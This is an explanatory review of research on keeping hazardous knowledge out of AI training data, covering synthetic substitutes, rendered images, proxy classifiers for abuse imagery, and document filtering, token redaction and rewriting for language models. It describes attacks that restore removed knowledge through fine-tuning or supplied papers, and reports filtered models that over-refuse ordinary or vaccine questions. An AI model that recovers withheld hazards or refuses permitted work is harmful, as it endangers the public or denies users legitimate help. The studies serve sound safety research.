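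Stern and colleagues also found that an earlier gain depended on a weak baseline. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) had reported up to 6% better perplexity with a warm-up. Stern and colleagues repeated one of its experiments and got a 5.4% improvement. They then changed the scale of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. This change alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the model with the warm-up no longer had an advantage.

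Jiang and colleagues looked for a simple explanation of this kind. They shuffled the weights within each layer after the warm-up, which kept their sizes but destroyed their arrangement, and almost all of the benefit disappeared. This shows that the warm-up puts real structure into the weights, but an ordinary model with a better start might still catch up.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) reported more positive results in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models of up to seven billion parameters and tested them on ten benchmarks. A three-billion-parameter model trained first on crossing brackets gained 1.3 points on average over runs of up to 100 billion tokens of a web-heavy mixture, and it reached a given score with at least 21 billion fewer tokens. At seven billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points. An equally long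 warm-up on ordinary text did little, so the extra training steps cannot explain the difference.

Their results do not support Hu and colleagues' explanation. The models improved more reliably at finding and repeating earlier material than at judging grammar. Abstract data helped when it required a model to locate a specific earlier position, whether or not the data had a grammar. Training on removing duplicates from a list, which only requires remembering what has already appeared, lowered scores by 7.2 points on average. Jiang and colleagues had found the same task among the most useful for their small models, so results at one scale may not predict results at another.

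The two autumn studies partly measured different things. A gain in one narrow skill may not show up in the average loss, as happened in the stack experiments. Some disagreement remains, because Stern and colleagues did not see many gains on benchmarks either. They also point out that Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the initial weights, though Stern and colleagues did not test the stack task. Abstract data can probably strengthen retrieval, and perhaps step-by-step reasoning, in models of modest size. It is much less likely to offer a general advantage over good text.

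Researchers also disagree about which effects of training on abstract sequences last. Stern and colleagues found that models began to lose their ability on the sequences as soon as language training started. Mixing the sequences into the text throughout language training prevented this but did not significantly improve the loss on text. This does not refute the stack results, because a model could forget how to predict brackets and still be better at multi-hop questions. But it makes it harder to say exactly what the model retains.

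### What ordinary data still supplies

A developer trying to withhold a hazard might accept abstract data as a less efficient substitute if it made the model safer. But ordinary text already teaches much the same general skills, and a filtered corpus still contains a great deal of it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, for instance, kept their reading skill. Abstract data would be most valuable if filtering removed so much text that general skills suffered, and the published filters don't do that.

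Lee and colleagues hope eventually to pretrain a model entirely on clean synthetic data and then teach it meaning from a small, curated collection of natural language. A developer could then inspect every document that supplied facts, which is impossible with a web-sized corpus. No one has come close to this. In all the language experiments above, the abstract phase used far less data than the ordinary training. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed web text from the later training, leaving only code and mathematics, the average gain from brackets fell from 1.9 points to 0.2.

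The skills are also very general. Retrieval helps with almost any document, but troubleshooting a laboratory culture requires knowing how cultures behave. A program could generate practice in troubleshooting only if its rules described the relevant biology. As those rules became more realistic, the sequences would presumably stop being abstract, and the developer would again have to decide which biology was safe to include.

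### Real documents with altered particulars

Another approach keeps the complexity of real documents but changes their details. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the AllSpark Team collected 3,515 public documents, including technical standards, court opinions and company filings. A language model renamed the people and organisations in them, changed numbers, renumbered sections and reordered lists. The team's aim was to train a model to learn from the document in front of it, not to improve safety. Many public documents are already in the training data of current models, which can therefore answer questions about them from memory. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it, then scored almost zero once the team had altered the standard.

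The language model that altered the documents also wrote questions about each one and listed criteria for a good answer. A "teacher" model then answered every question twice, with the document and without it. The team kept a question only if the teacher met at least 60% of the criteria with the document and at most 30% without it, and if the gap was at least 40 percentage points. About a third of the questions failed at first. With 3,000 examples, a model trained on questions that passed scored 19.2% on the main test, compared with 17.8% for one trained on unchecked questions.

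The team fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on the teacher's reasoning and answers for the 9,625 examples in the finished set. On CL-bench, a set of difficult tasks based on long documents, the model's score rose from 13.7% to 22.8%. Further training that rewarded answers for meeting the criteria raised it to 24.6%. The model's knowledge hardly changed. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, went from 20.9% to 18.7% after fine-tuning and was 20.4% after the further training.

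A good substitute should improve a skill while leaving knowledge flat, as happened here. The result shows that a model can learn to use documents better without learning many new facts. But this model already knew plenty of facts from ordinary pretraining, and the tests covered general knowledge rather than a subject the team was trying to withhold, so the result does not establish that a model could acquire the skill without ever having had the facts.

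The team also tried documents written entirely by language models. These tended to be logically simple and similar to one another, and models trained on them improved little. The main text gives no figures for this comparison, but there is related evidence from pretraining. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on web pages, on web pages rephrased by a model, and on textbook-style chapters that a model composed from keywords. Rephrased text alone was no better than the original web pages, and the invented textbooks alone were clearly worse. But when there was a lot of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss as web pages alone five to ten times faster. Real documents seem to contain variety and complexity that models don't yet reproduce when they write from scratch.

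This makes it hard to replace dangerous scientific papers with invented ones. Altering real papers would keep their intricacy, but it could also keep the hazard. Changing the names and numbers in a laboratory protocol might make it unusable as written, but would leave the order of the steps and the reasons for them intact. So rewriting for safety has to remove more than the AllSpark Team did.

The skill itself may be a concern too. By the AllSpark Team's rough count, its model improved most on tasks built around fictional material, where fine-tuning raised its score from 17.5% to 31.1%. On tasks based on public documents, the score rose from 9.0% to 12.2%. If this skill is as general as it looks, a filtered model that had it would presumably also make better use of a hazardous paper placed in its prompt. Neither the team nor the researchers who worked with abstract data tested a hazardous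 field, so the size of that effect hasn't been measured.

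## Images: renders, simulations and filtered photographs

Data that teaches an image model what particular things look like has to depict those things or something close to them, which brackets and fractals do not. Developers have had the most success with such data in recognition, where a model only has to name what is in a picture or draw a box around it.

### How renders teach recognition

A render comes with exact labels because the software placed every object in the 3D scene. People who label photographs trace outlines by hand, which is slow, and they don't always agree on details such as where a nose ends. In their renders of uranium hexafluoride cylinders, Gastelum and colleagues also stored each pixel's distance from the camera, which people can't judge accurately from a photograph.

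Rendering also lets the developer control what varies between images. If most photographs of an object show it in sunshine, a model may learn to detect sunshine rather than the object. With a 3D scene, the developer can show the object in any lighting, or render the same view without the object.

In domain randomisation, the developer picks each image's lighting, camera angle, background and surface colours at random, sometimes without caring whether the result looks plausible. The object's shape is then one of the few things that stay the same, so the model has to rely on it. If the renders vary enough, a real photograph should be just one more variation. Gastelum and colleagues randomised the number and arrangement of cylinders, the camera and its lens, the lighting, the paint and the wear. They cite 2018 work on domain randomisation by Jonathan Tremblay and others for the view that training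 images needn't be extremely realistic.

The main alternative is to make renders look more like photographs. Some researchers train another model to retouch them, but the retouching can change what a picture shows, so that the exact labels no longer match it. Others improve the rendering itself.

### Faces that belong to nobody

The best published result for renders alone came from realistic images. In *Fake it till you make it*, Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues at Microsoft (2021) rendered 100,000 pictures of people who do not exist. For each picture, their software picked a random head shape and expression, then added skin, hair, clothes and surroundings from large libraries. Artists had made 512 hairstyles for the scalp alone, with every hair as a separate 3D strand. Rendering took 48 hours on 150 graphics processors and cost an estimated $7,200.

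The team trained fairly standard image models on the renders and tested them on photographs. One task was to label each pixel as skin, nose, lip and so on. On the Helen test set, the model trained on renders scored 92.0 out of 100, while the same model trained on Helen's 2,000 training photographs scored 91.6. On a newer set with about 18,000 training photographs, the model scored 90.1 when trained on renders and 90.9 when trained on the photographs.

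Another task was to locate 68 points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes. The model trained on renders was more accurate than the one trained on photographs. Its average error was 3.09% of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes, compared with 3.37%, and on a harder set of pictures it was 4.86%, compared with 5.77%. The best earlier method trained on photographs was slightly more accurate than either model, with errors of 2.72% and 4.52%.

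The error on the easier pictures rose from 3.09% to 3.36% when the renders had no hair or clothes. It rose to 4.25% when the researchers stopped blurring, warping and adding noise to the images during training. Renders are unnaturally clean, and a model trained only on clean images apparently performs badly on ordinary photographs.

The claim to have used "synthetic data alone" needs some qualification. The head shapes came from 3D scans of 511 real people, and most of the expressions came from photographs that people had annotated. A small extra model was trained to convert the renders' labels into the ones human annotators use. For example, annotators mark the jaw along the visible edge of the face, while the 3D model puts it where the bone would be. The extra model was trained on human labels but not on photographs. Without it, the error from the renders was 5.61%. The correction seems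 fair in a test of vision, because it deals with a convention about where to draw lines. But a developer whose real data is secret may have no human labels to learn the convention from.

The Microsoft team could have used photographs of real faces, but preferred renders because of privacy, the cost of labelling and the biases in collections of real photographs. The study shows how well a substitute can teach a skill, but it doesn't test whether a substitute can keep out hazardous knowledge, because faces aren't dual-use knowledge.

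### Aircraft seen from above

Labelled satellite images are scarce because they take a lot of time and money to produce. *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2020) combines 253 satellite scenes, in which people marked about 14,700 aircraft, with 50,000 rendered images containing roughly 630,000 aircraft. The renders simulate 15 locations in rain, snow, cloud and sunshine.

The researchers trained the same type of model on the real images, on the renders, and on the renders followed by about a tenth of the real images. They tested each version on real images it had not trained on. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well a model found each aircraft and how closely it fitted a box around it. In the right-hand column, the model also had to tell small, medium and large civil aircraft apart.

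| Training data | Finding aircraft | Also judging their size class |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| Renders only | 54.9 | 35.9 |
| Renders, then about a tenth of the real images | 69.2 | 63.1 |

The model trained on renders found most of the aircraft, and with a looser standard for the boxes it scored 87.0, compared with 96.8 for real images. Many of its mistakes were false alarms, in which it mistook patches of snow, ground markings or airport vehicles for aircraft. Its score fell much more when it had to judge size. Renders may therefore be good enough for teaching a model to spot a type of object but not to tell similar versions of it apart, a skill that security work often depends on.

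Adding a tenth of the real images closed most of the gap. It's hard to say how much the renders contributed, because the published comparison lacks a model trained on that tenth alone. The tests may also have favoured real training data somewhat, since the training and test images could show the same airfield on different dates.

### Cylinders for nuclear inspectors

Of these three image collections, only Limbo, the set of cylinder renders, stands in for data withheld for security. Companies, governments and the IAEA may regard pictures of nuclear facilities as sensitive. Gastelum and colleagues add that some useful photographs may not exist, because inspectors might need to recognise feasible equipment that hardly anyone has built.

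The researchers first checked that their models could learn from the renders. Ten models trained on 5,000 renders of one type of cylinder did well on new renders. Precision, the share of flagged images that contained a cylinder, was over 87%. Recall, the share of images with a cylinder that the models flagged, was over 85%.

Models did much worse on real photographs. The team trained another ten models on a smaller type of cylinder, using empty backgrounds as negative examples. On photographs, their precision was about 28% and their recall about 50%. The two tests involved different cylinders, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference probably explains only a little of the drop.

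Many of the false alarms came from harmless objects with a similar shape. The models had learned to detect round, industrial objects in general, because their negative examples contained no such objects. The researchers therefore rendered look-alikes such as propane tanks, beer kegs and wine barrels, and trained new models with these as the negative examples. Precision rose to about 58%, while recall fell to about 35%. At these rates, in a collection with 100 photographs that show a cylinder, the first models would find 50 of them and raise around 130 false alarms, while the later ones would find 35 and raise around 25. An inspector with little time might prefer the later models, but those models would miss almost two-thirds of the cylinders.

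The models also struggled with cylinders in rows until the team rendered rows, and some detectors marked people as cylinders, so the team added synthetic people. Renders let a developer repair a particular weakness by changing the scene. But the researchers could only find the weaknesses by testing on real photographs, so a developer without access to such photographs would have to rely on someone who had it.

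In earlier work, Gastelum and Shead added small numbers of real images to the renders and got about the same performance. The apparent conflict with RarePlanes may be due to the amount of real data. A tenth of the RarePlanes training set may have contained a thousand aircraft, far more real data than a safeguards researcher can expect.

Gastelum and coauthors did not tune their models for the best possible score, so the figures are rough. They also report that their colleagues often could not tell the renders from photographs, and when they could, they still recognised the cylinders in both. The models must have been relying on features that people ignore, and more tuning might not fix that. Researchers were still working on this mismatch in *Reducing the Feature Distance between Real and Synthetic Data* (2025), an article on image models for nuclear safeguards.

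The team took the cylinder's dimensions from published standards. An equally accurate render of secret equipment would require a 3D model that could be as sensitive as the photographs it replaced.

### Images generated from private ones

Developers can train an image generator on the private pictures and share its output, which avoids the need to build 3D models. *SoK* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey with its own experiments, tested this with celebrity faces, skin conditions and chest X-rays. It measured privacy by checking whether an attacker could tell that a particular picture had been in the training data.

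Classifiers trained on the best synthetic images could balance accuracy and privacy better than classifiers trained on the real images with a standard privacy method. For faces and skin, sharing a classifier trained on the synthetic images was often safer than sharing the images themselves, but for X-rays, some methods made sharing the images less risky.

These results don't carry over to dual-use material. A privacy method succeeds if it hides the individual patients and keeps the general pattern of the disease. With hazardous material, the general pattern may be what the developer wants to withhold. A generator that had learned a weapon's design from a thousand confidential photographs could reveal the design without reproducing any of them.

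### Classifiers that help police

Police and child-protection organisations have to review huge amounts of suspected child sexual abuse imagery, and the work harms the people who do it. Software could spare them some of this work by sorting the files. But researchers are not allowed to hold the real material, for legal and ethical reasons that have more to do with protecting victims than with dual use. Training a model on it is risky even for those who are allowed to hold it, because the model can leak information about its training images. *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK government prohibits training models on its national database, even when law enforcement handles the data.

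Researchers therefore train models on lawful tasks that teach part of the skill, such as estimating a person's age or recognising a type of room. Coelho and colleagues call these proxy tasks. The authorities then test the finished model on the real material and report the scores.

Coelho and colleagues built a model that classifies rooms. It learned from public photographs to judge how similar two scenes are. It classifies a new picture by comparing it with five labelled examples of each type of room, without changing its weights. Police can supply the examples on their own computers, so nothing sensitive gets into the model. The table shows the accuracy, on public photographs and on police material, of this model and an earlier one from *Leveraging self-supervised learning for scene classification in child sexual abuse imagery*, by Valois and colleagues.

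| Model | Public photographs | Police material |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 71.6% | 36.7% |
| Newer model, with public examples | 69.3% | 43.4% |
| Newer model, with examples from the collection it was tested on | 73.5% | 63.4% |

Both models lost a lot of accuracy on real cases when they relied only on public data. The newer one recovered much of it with just five police-held examples of each room type. The police test was small, with 374 pictures labelled by one officer, and covered only six of the eight room types. The pattern is still convincing because two different models showed it and the police had a plausible explanation, that bedrooms in the public collection often look like pictures from a magazine.

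Recognising a room also gives only a clue to whether an image shows abuse. When Coelho and colleagues used the same model to separate abuse images from other images in a police test set, it was right 65.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught most of the abuse images but wrongly flagged many of the others.

Combining several proxy tasks works better. In *Classifying by Proxy*, Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues (2026) ran 2,138 images held by Brazil's Federal Police through seven existing models, trained to recognize features such as age, pose, objects and scenes, and then trained a small model to combine the results. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without abuse, averaged 90.0% in repeated tests on different parts of the collection. An earlier system that used only public training data reached 79.8% ordinary accuracy.

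The improvement depended on real material, because the small final model learned from numerical summaries of the police images. That model is the only part of the system that Ernesto and colleagues cannot share. Their highest score, 91.9%, is a little inflated because it comes from the images they used to choose the best combination of models. That combination scored 87.0% on images they had set aside. A single general-purpose image model, with a similar small model on top, scored 86.1% on those images, so the proxy tasks added little accuracy there. The proxy tasks did make it easier to see why the system flagged an image, which matters to the police.

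Researchers can also leave the data where it is and send their software to it. For *Detecting sexually explicit content*, Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024) ran all their programs remotely on an isolated server, using images from an online service for reporting illegal content. They too wanted results that were easy to interpret, because researchers who cannot look at the images have few other ways to find out why a model fails.

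### Filtering what an image generator learns

Developers of image generators, by contrast, usually have more photographs than they need and want to remove the ones that would teach a model to produce something harmful. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from the training data of DALL·E 2, released in 2022. The model learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, too many for people to check. OpenAI trained classifiers on a few hundred examples of each kind, then improved them by asking people to label the pictures that were difficult for the classifiers.

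OpenAI set the filters to catch nearly all harmful images, even if they also removed many harmless ones. It reasoned that it could teach the model more later, but that making it forget something would be much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those images did not break the company's rules. OpenAI doesn't say what the harmless ones showed, but a classifier set this cautiously will tend to flag anything that resembles its target, as the cylinder detectors did with propane tanks.

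OpenAI tested its filters by training two versions of an earlier generator with the same settings, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and violent content when prompted for it, though the company gives no figures. It was also more biased. When prompted for a chief executive, the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

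The captions helped explain this, because the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in them by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. Ernesto and colleagues give some independent reason to suspect classifier bias. A police expert who examined their system found that its nudity model, built by a different team, treated swimwear differently on girls and boys.

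OpenAI's remedy was to make some of the remaining images count for more in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, using equal numbers of each, and gave each remaining picture this weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Filtering has made pictures like it four times rarer as a share of the data, so each remaining one counts four times.

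This classifier has to be fairly weak. A perfect one would identify exactly which pictures the filter removes, so it would give all the remaining pictures the same weight and correct nothing. A weaker classifier detects only broad categories, such as pictures of women, and raises the weight of the remaining pictures in the categories that lost the most. With the new weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values.

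Reweighting a generator's training images is roughly like replacing documents removed from a language model's training data with related harmless ones. It can't help when a filter removes every picture of some harmless thing, because the developer has no pictures of it left to count more heavily.

OpenAI later went further with DALL·E 3, relaxing its broad filters on sexual and violent images and relying more on narrow ones for the worst categories. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* connects this change with the bias against pictures of women and again mentions that the filter itself may have learned a bias. OpenAI evidently decided that its earlier filters had removed too much useful data.

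Stability AI reached a similar conclusion about Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator it released in November 2022. The company had used a classifier to score each training image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be explicit, and had removed everything above 0.1. About two weeks later it released version 2.1, which it had trained further after raising the cutoff to 0.98. Stability AI acknowledged that the stricter filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the training data and made it harder to generate good pictures of them.

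Many users made the stronger claim that removing nudity had made the model worse at anatomy and caused distorted bodies. This is plausible, since artists study nudes to learn anatomy, but the release is poor evidence for it. Version 2.0 also had a new component for interpreting prompts, and Stability AI did not publish an otherwise identical model trained without the filter. Training on fewer pictures of people could also explain the worse figures, whether or not the missing pictures were nudes.

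On child sexual abuse imagery, published evaluations such as *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) find that filters miss some images and give only limited protection.

### Why recognition is the easier case

Someone who steals the cylinder detector gets a program that draws boxes around cylinders, but an image generator may reproduce the hazardous content it has learned when prompted. It can also copy training images exactly. When OpenAI tested a predecessor of DALL·E 2 with 50,000 prompts from its training data, it found a few hundred pictures that duplicated training images. It found none after removing near-duplicates, which had made up almost a quarter of the training data.

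Substitute images for training a recognition model can also leave out a lot, because they only need to show the features that distinguish an object from its look-alikes. For a cylinder, those are mostly on the outside. An image generator, however, learns to produce whatever its training images show. If the substitutes are crude, it will draw crude versions, and any substitute accurate enough to teach it to draw the hazard faithfully already contains the hazardous information.

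Detectors are also simpler to test than filtered generators. The police can run a detector on real cases and publish only a percentage. Testing directly whether a filtered generator can still make the withheld material requires trying to make it, which may be illegal or dangerous.

Detectors still carry some risk. Ernesto and colleagues warn that people could use a freely available detector of abuse imagery to search for the material instead of removing it, and a detector trained on real images may leak information about them. A developer can reduce the first risk by restricting who gets the detector, and the second by keeping real images out of its training. Language models share the harder problem of image generators, because they produce text, the same medium as the hazardous documents a developer wants to withhold.

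## Text: removing, redacting and rewriting hazardous passages

A document that contains hazardous material usually contains much that is harmless. A paper on a dangerous virus may include pages of ordinary cell biology, and a long news story may include a single sentence of medical detail. A developer preparing text for a language model can delete the whole document, redact the hazardous words, or have another model rewrite it. The table applies each treatment to an invented sentence, with medicine as the withheld domain.

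| Treatment | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| None | After the flood, a nurse gave the farmer penicillin for an infected cut, and he was back in the fields by Monday. |
| Removing the document | Nothing, or a different document in its place |
| Redacting with a placeholder | After the flood, a ■ gave the farmer ■ for an ■ ■, and he was back in the fields by Monday. |
| Redacting by loss masking | The whole sentence, but with no training in predicting "nurse", "penicillin" or "infected cut" |
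| Rewriting | After the flood, the farmer needed a few days' rest, and he was back in the fields by Monday. |

Deleting the document also removes the information about the flood and the fields. Redaction keeps that information, but it needs a classifier that can classify individual words. Rewriting produces fluent text without gaps, but the developer has to trust the rewriting model to remove the right material.

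### Removing whole documents

Most earlier open studies of safety filtering used models with fewer than two billion parameters. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and their coauthors trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They stopped training there because the unfiltered model could by then answer half of the WMDP biology questions, enough for a filter to make a measurable difference.

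A web corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents, so the team needed a filter that used little compute. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology collection, and a simple program searched the corpus for those terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks. A small text classifier then sorted the rest by topic, since a page that mentions pathogens may only be giving advice on washing vegetables. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much compute as training.

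The team built two filtered corpora. For the stricter one, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught, 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage. For the milder one, they used the classifier in the final stage, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%, and replaced the removed documents with biology documents that the classifier had cleared. Both versions leaned towards removing too much because the researchers worried more about missing hazardous text than about losing harmless text.

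When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on the hazard questions. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text. Some of the remaining score may not reflect knowledge of biology. Certain attacks on the models' internal activity raised the multiple-choice scores but not the scores from separately scored answers, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

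The team found that filtering caused no overall decline on tests outside biology, which covered 53 MMLU subjects, reading comprehension and common sense. They caution that removing so much text might change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

### Putting the knowledge back

The team then trained the finished models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods applied after pretraining. The run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, that isn't much in absolute terms, and anyone able to do a hundred steps could probably do a few thousand more.

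A companion experiment gives better evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. The team trained the same models on Wikipedia articles with no special connection to biological threats. The models protected by circuit breaking soon began answering hazard questions again, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles evidently disrupted a safeguard that hid knowledge but couldn't supply the detailed knowledge that the filtered models had never learned.

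Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the missing information. To test this, the team had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each easy for a non-expert with the abstract and hard without it. The filtered models answered well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking gave more protection because it interfered with the models' ability to use what they read. Models with both safeguards resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either alone, but none withstood further training combined with a supplied abstract.

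O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness could be useful to a company that runs the model on its own computers. It could give vetted scientists a version connected to a database of dual-use papers, and give everyone else the same model without the database. The company would need to train only one model, though the arrangement wouldn't work with open weights.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

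Chen and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and got a much smaller change. The score on hazard questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of 33% of the unfiltered model's score above guessing. At the extremes of the published error margins, that loss could be as little as 25% or as much as 41%.

The figure also depends on how strictly the team set the filter. Their classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and the cutoff they chose determined how much was removed. The 33% comes from a cutoff that caused no significant loss on any harmless test. When they filtered too strictly, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology fell most. O'Brien and colleagues accepted removing more harmless text from the start, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies, though the models, subjects and questions also differed.

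The most useful lesson from Anthropic's experiment may be about choosing a classifier. The team compared several ways of detecting hazardous documents:

- They fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples.
- They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, a written set of rules and asked it to flag violations.
- They built a model specialised in harmful text and flagged any document that it predicted much better than an ordinary model did.
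- They trained a very cheap classifier that looks only at words and pairs of words.
- They searched for a list of hazardous names.

The team had no labelled documents for comparing these methods, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered exam questions in ordinary chemistry and biology to produce harmless documents, and a version without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. The researchers scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged documents that were harmful with the share of harmful documents that were flagged. Claude with written rules scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

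Claude had the highest test score of the classifiers but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. The team therefore used the small model for the full scan and, in one version of the filter, added Claude as a second step. Adding Claude clearly made the filter worse. That version did worst of all, leaving the trained model slightly better at hazard questions than one trained with no filtering. The small model on its own produced the best results, matched only by a version that added the list of names. Claude never filtered the corpus by itself, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have done.

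Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents were too different from the generated ones, which seems likely. An exam answer written by a model is short and stays on its subject, while a web page may mention something hazardous in passing among paragraphs about something else. The researchers also suggest that harm is hard to define in instructions and easier to learn from labelled examples. Either way, a developer can't safely choose a filter by its score on generated documents. The only sure test is to train a model on the text the filter lets through, which is expensive.

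### Redacting single words

Rathi and Radford wanted a more precise filter than one that removes whole documents, partly because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model that Radford helped develop, learned some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a little of it. To prevent this, a document filter would have had to delete many English pages to remove a few French sentences.

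The researchers needed labels for single words in order to redact them, and no such labels existed. They made them using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Another language model sorted descriptions of the features and found about 600 that concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. Its neighbours also counted if they activated at least one, so that the label would cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

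This was too slow for an entire corpus, so Rathi and Radford used the labels to train a small classifier. Its F1 score was 0.894, compared with 0.941 for a similar classifier that judged whole documents. The two tasks are different, but the lower-scoring classifier still made the better filter, presumably because each of its mistakes affects only a word or two, while a mistake about a document affects the whole page.

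The researchers redacted in two ways. Loss masking leaves the medical words in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The model can still use them as context for later words, so it may still learn something about their meaning. Replacing the medical words with a placeholder hides them from the model, but it then has to learn from sentences with missing words.

Rathi and Radford compared redaction with document filtering in models of 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When two models were equally bad at predicting medical text, the one trained on redacted text was better at predicting papers in biology, a closely related field. Redaction had therefore removed medical knowledge with less loss of biology knowledge.

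Redaction's advantage over document filtering increased with model size. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the compute slowdown was 7,000-fold for redaction with a placeholder and about 30-fold for document filtering. The large models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams. Redaction caused a small loss in biology and no visible loss in other subjects.

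The models' written answers were often nonsense. In one, a model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, then repeated the word "bacteria" over and over. Another answer listed cancer and heart disease among the possible causes of dry lips. Redaction made answers to common health questions less likely to be correct, by a factor of 10 according to one part of the paper and up to 20 according to another. Answers to ordinary requests were about as good as before.

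Restoring the largest model's missing medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after redaction with a placeholder as after an unlearning method called RMU. It took three times as much after loss masking and one and a half times as much after document filtering. The figure for document filtering is surprisingly low next to the more than tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two results are only loosely comparable. O'Brien and his coauthors worked with larger models and measured exam answers, while Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicted medical text. Rathi and Radford also set their filters to balance missing medical text against removing harmless text, so more medical documents may have slipped through.

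Errors in the labels mattered a lot. With enough computing power for pretraining, a poor classifier could still give good results if it redacted more text, including some that was harmless. A token classifier could also learn from rough labels and improve on them, while a document classifier could not. This is encouraging for developers who want to withhold knowledge more specialised than medicine, because good labels for it would be scarce.

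### Can a model refuse what it does not understand?

People often object that a model without hazardous knowledge won't recognise a hazardous request and so can't learn to refuse it. In earlier work, models that had seen less abusive language were worse at identifying it, which gave the objection some support. Rathi and Radford tested the objection by training their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else.

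The model trained on text redacted with a placeholder refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. So in this experiment, the objection holds for document filtering but not for redaction with a placeholder.

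Rathi and Radford think the task is easy for the redacted model because it only has to detect unfamiliar words, and it has never seen the medical terms. Insults are harder to detect this way because they may consist entirely of common words, which a model has seen in other contexts even if its developer filtered out every insult. This would also explain why loss masking helped less, since the loss-masked model had seen the medical terms many times.

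If the explanation is right, a redacted model should distinguish medicine from other subjects but not one part of medicine from another. To check, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers could separate medical from non-medical words almost as well in a filtered model as in an unfiltered one. They were much worse at separating text on neurology from text on infectious disease.

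A broadly redacted model can learn to refuse a whole field, but it probably can't learn to answer the safe questions in that field and refuse the dangerous ones. If a company redacted all of virology, for example, its model might refuse to discuss vaccines as well.

### Rewriting harmful text as lessons

Rewriting should avoid this problem, because the model still trains on text about the subject, only in a safer form. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had a language model rewrite many of the harmful ones in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. They instructed it to keep the information, explain why it was sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read by itself. This produced more than 100 billion tokens of text, which they used in training 1.7-billion-parameter models.

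Their printed example starts from a web page about a postcard of lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was and how it came from racism. The part of the conversation shown in the paper mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. Rewriting seems to lose some details even when a developer wants to keep them. That might be welcome when the source is a dangerous protocol, but this team's instructions did nothing to control which details survived.

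The team turned the most harmful pages, those scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. They added the treatments one at a time and measured how often each finished model complied with harmful requests. All the models had received ordinary safety training, followed by some training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training.

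| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |

Marking harmful passages with a warning tag during pretraining reduced the rate further, to about 8%. The models did about as well on general tests as models trained on raw web text.

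Maini and colleagues found that removing all harmful material from the training data made the model comply with harmful requests more often. They conclude that a model needs some exposure to such material to learn how to respond to it.

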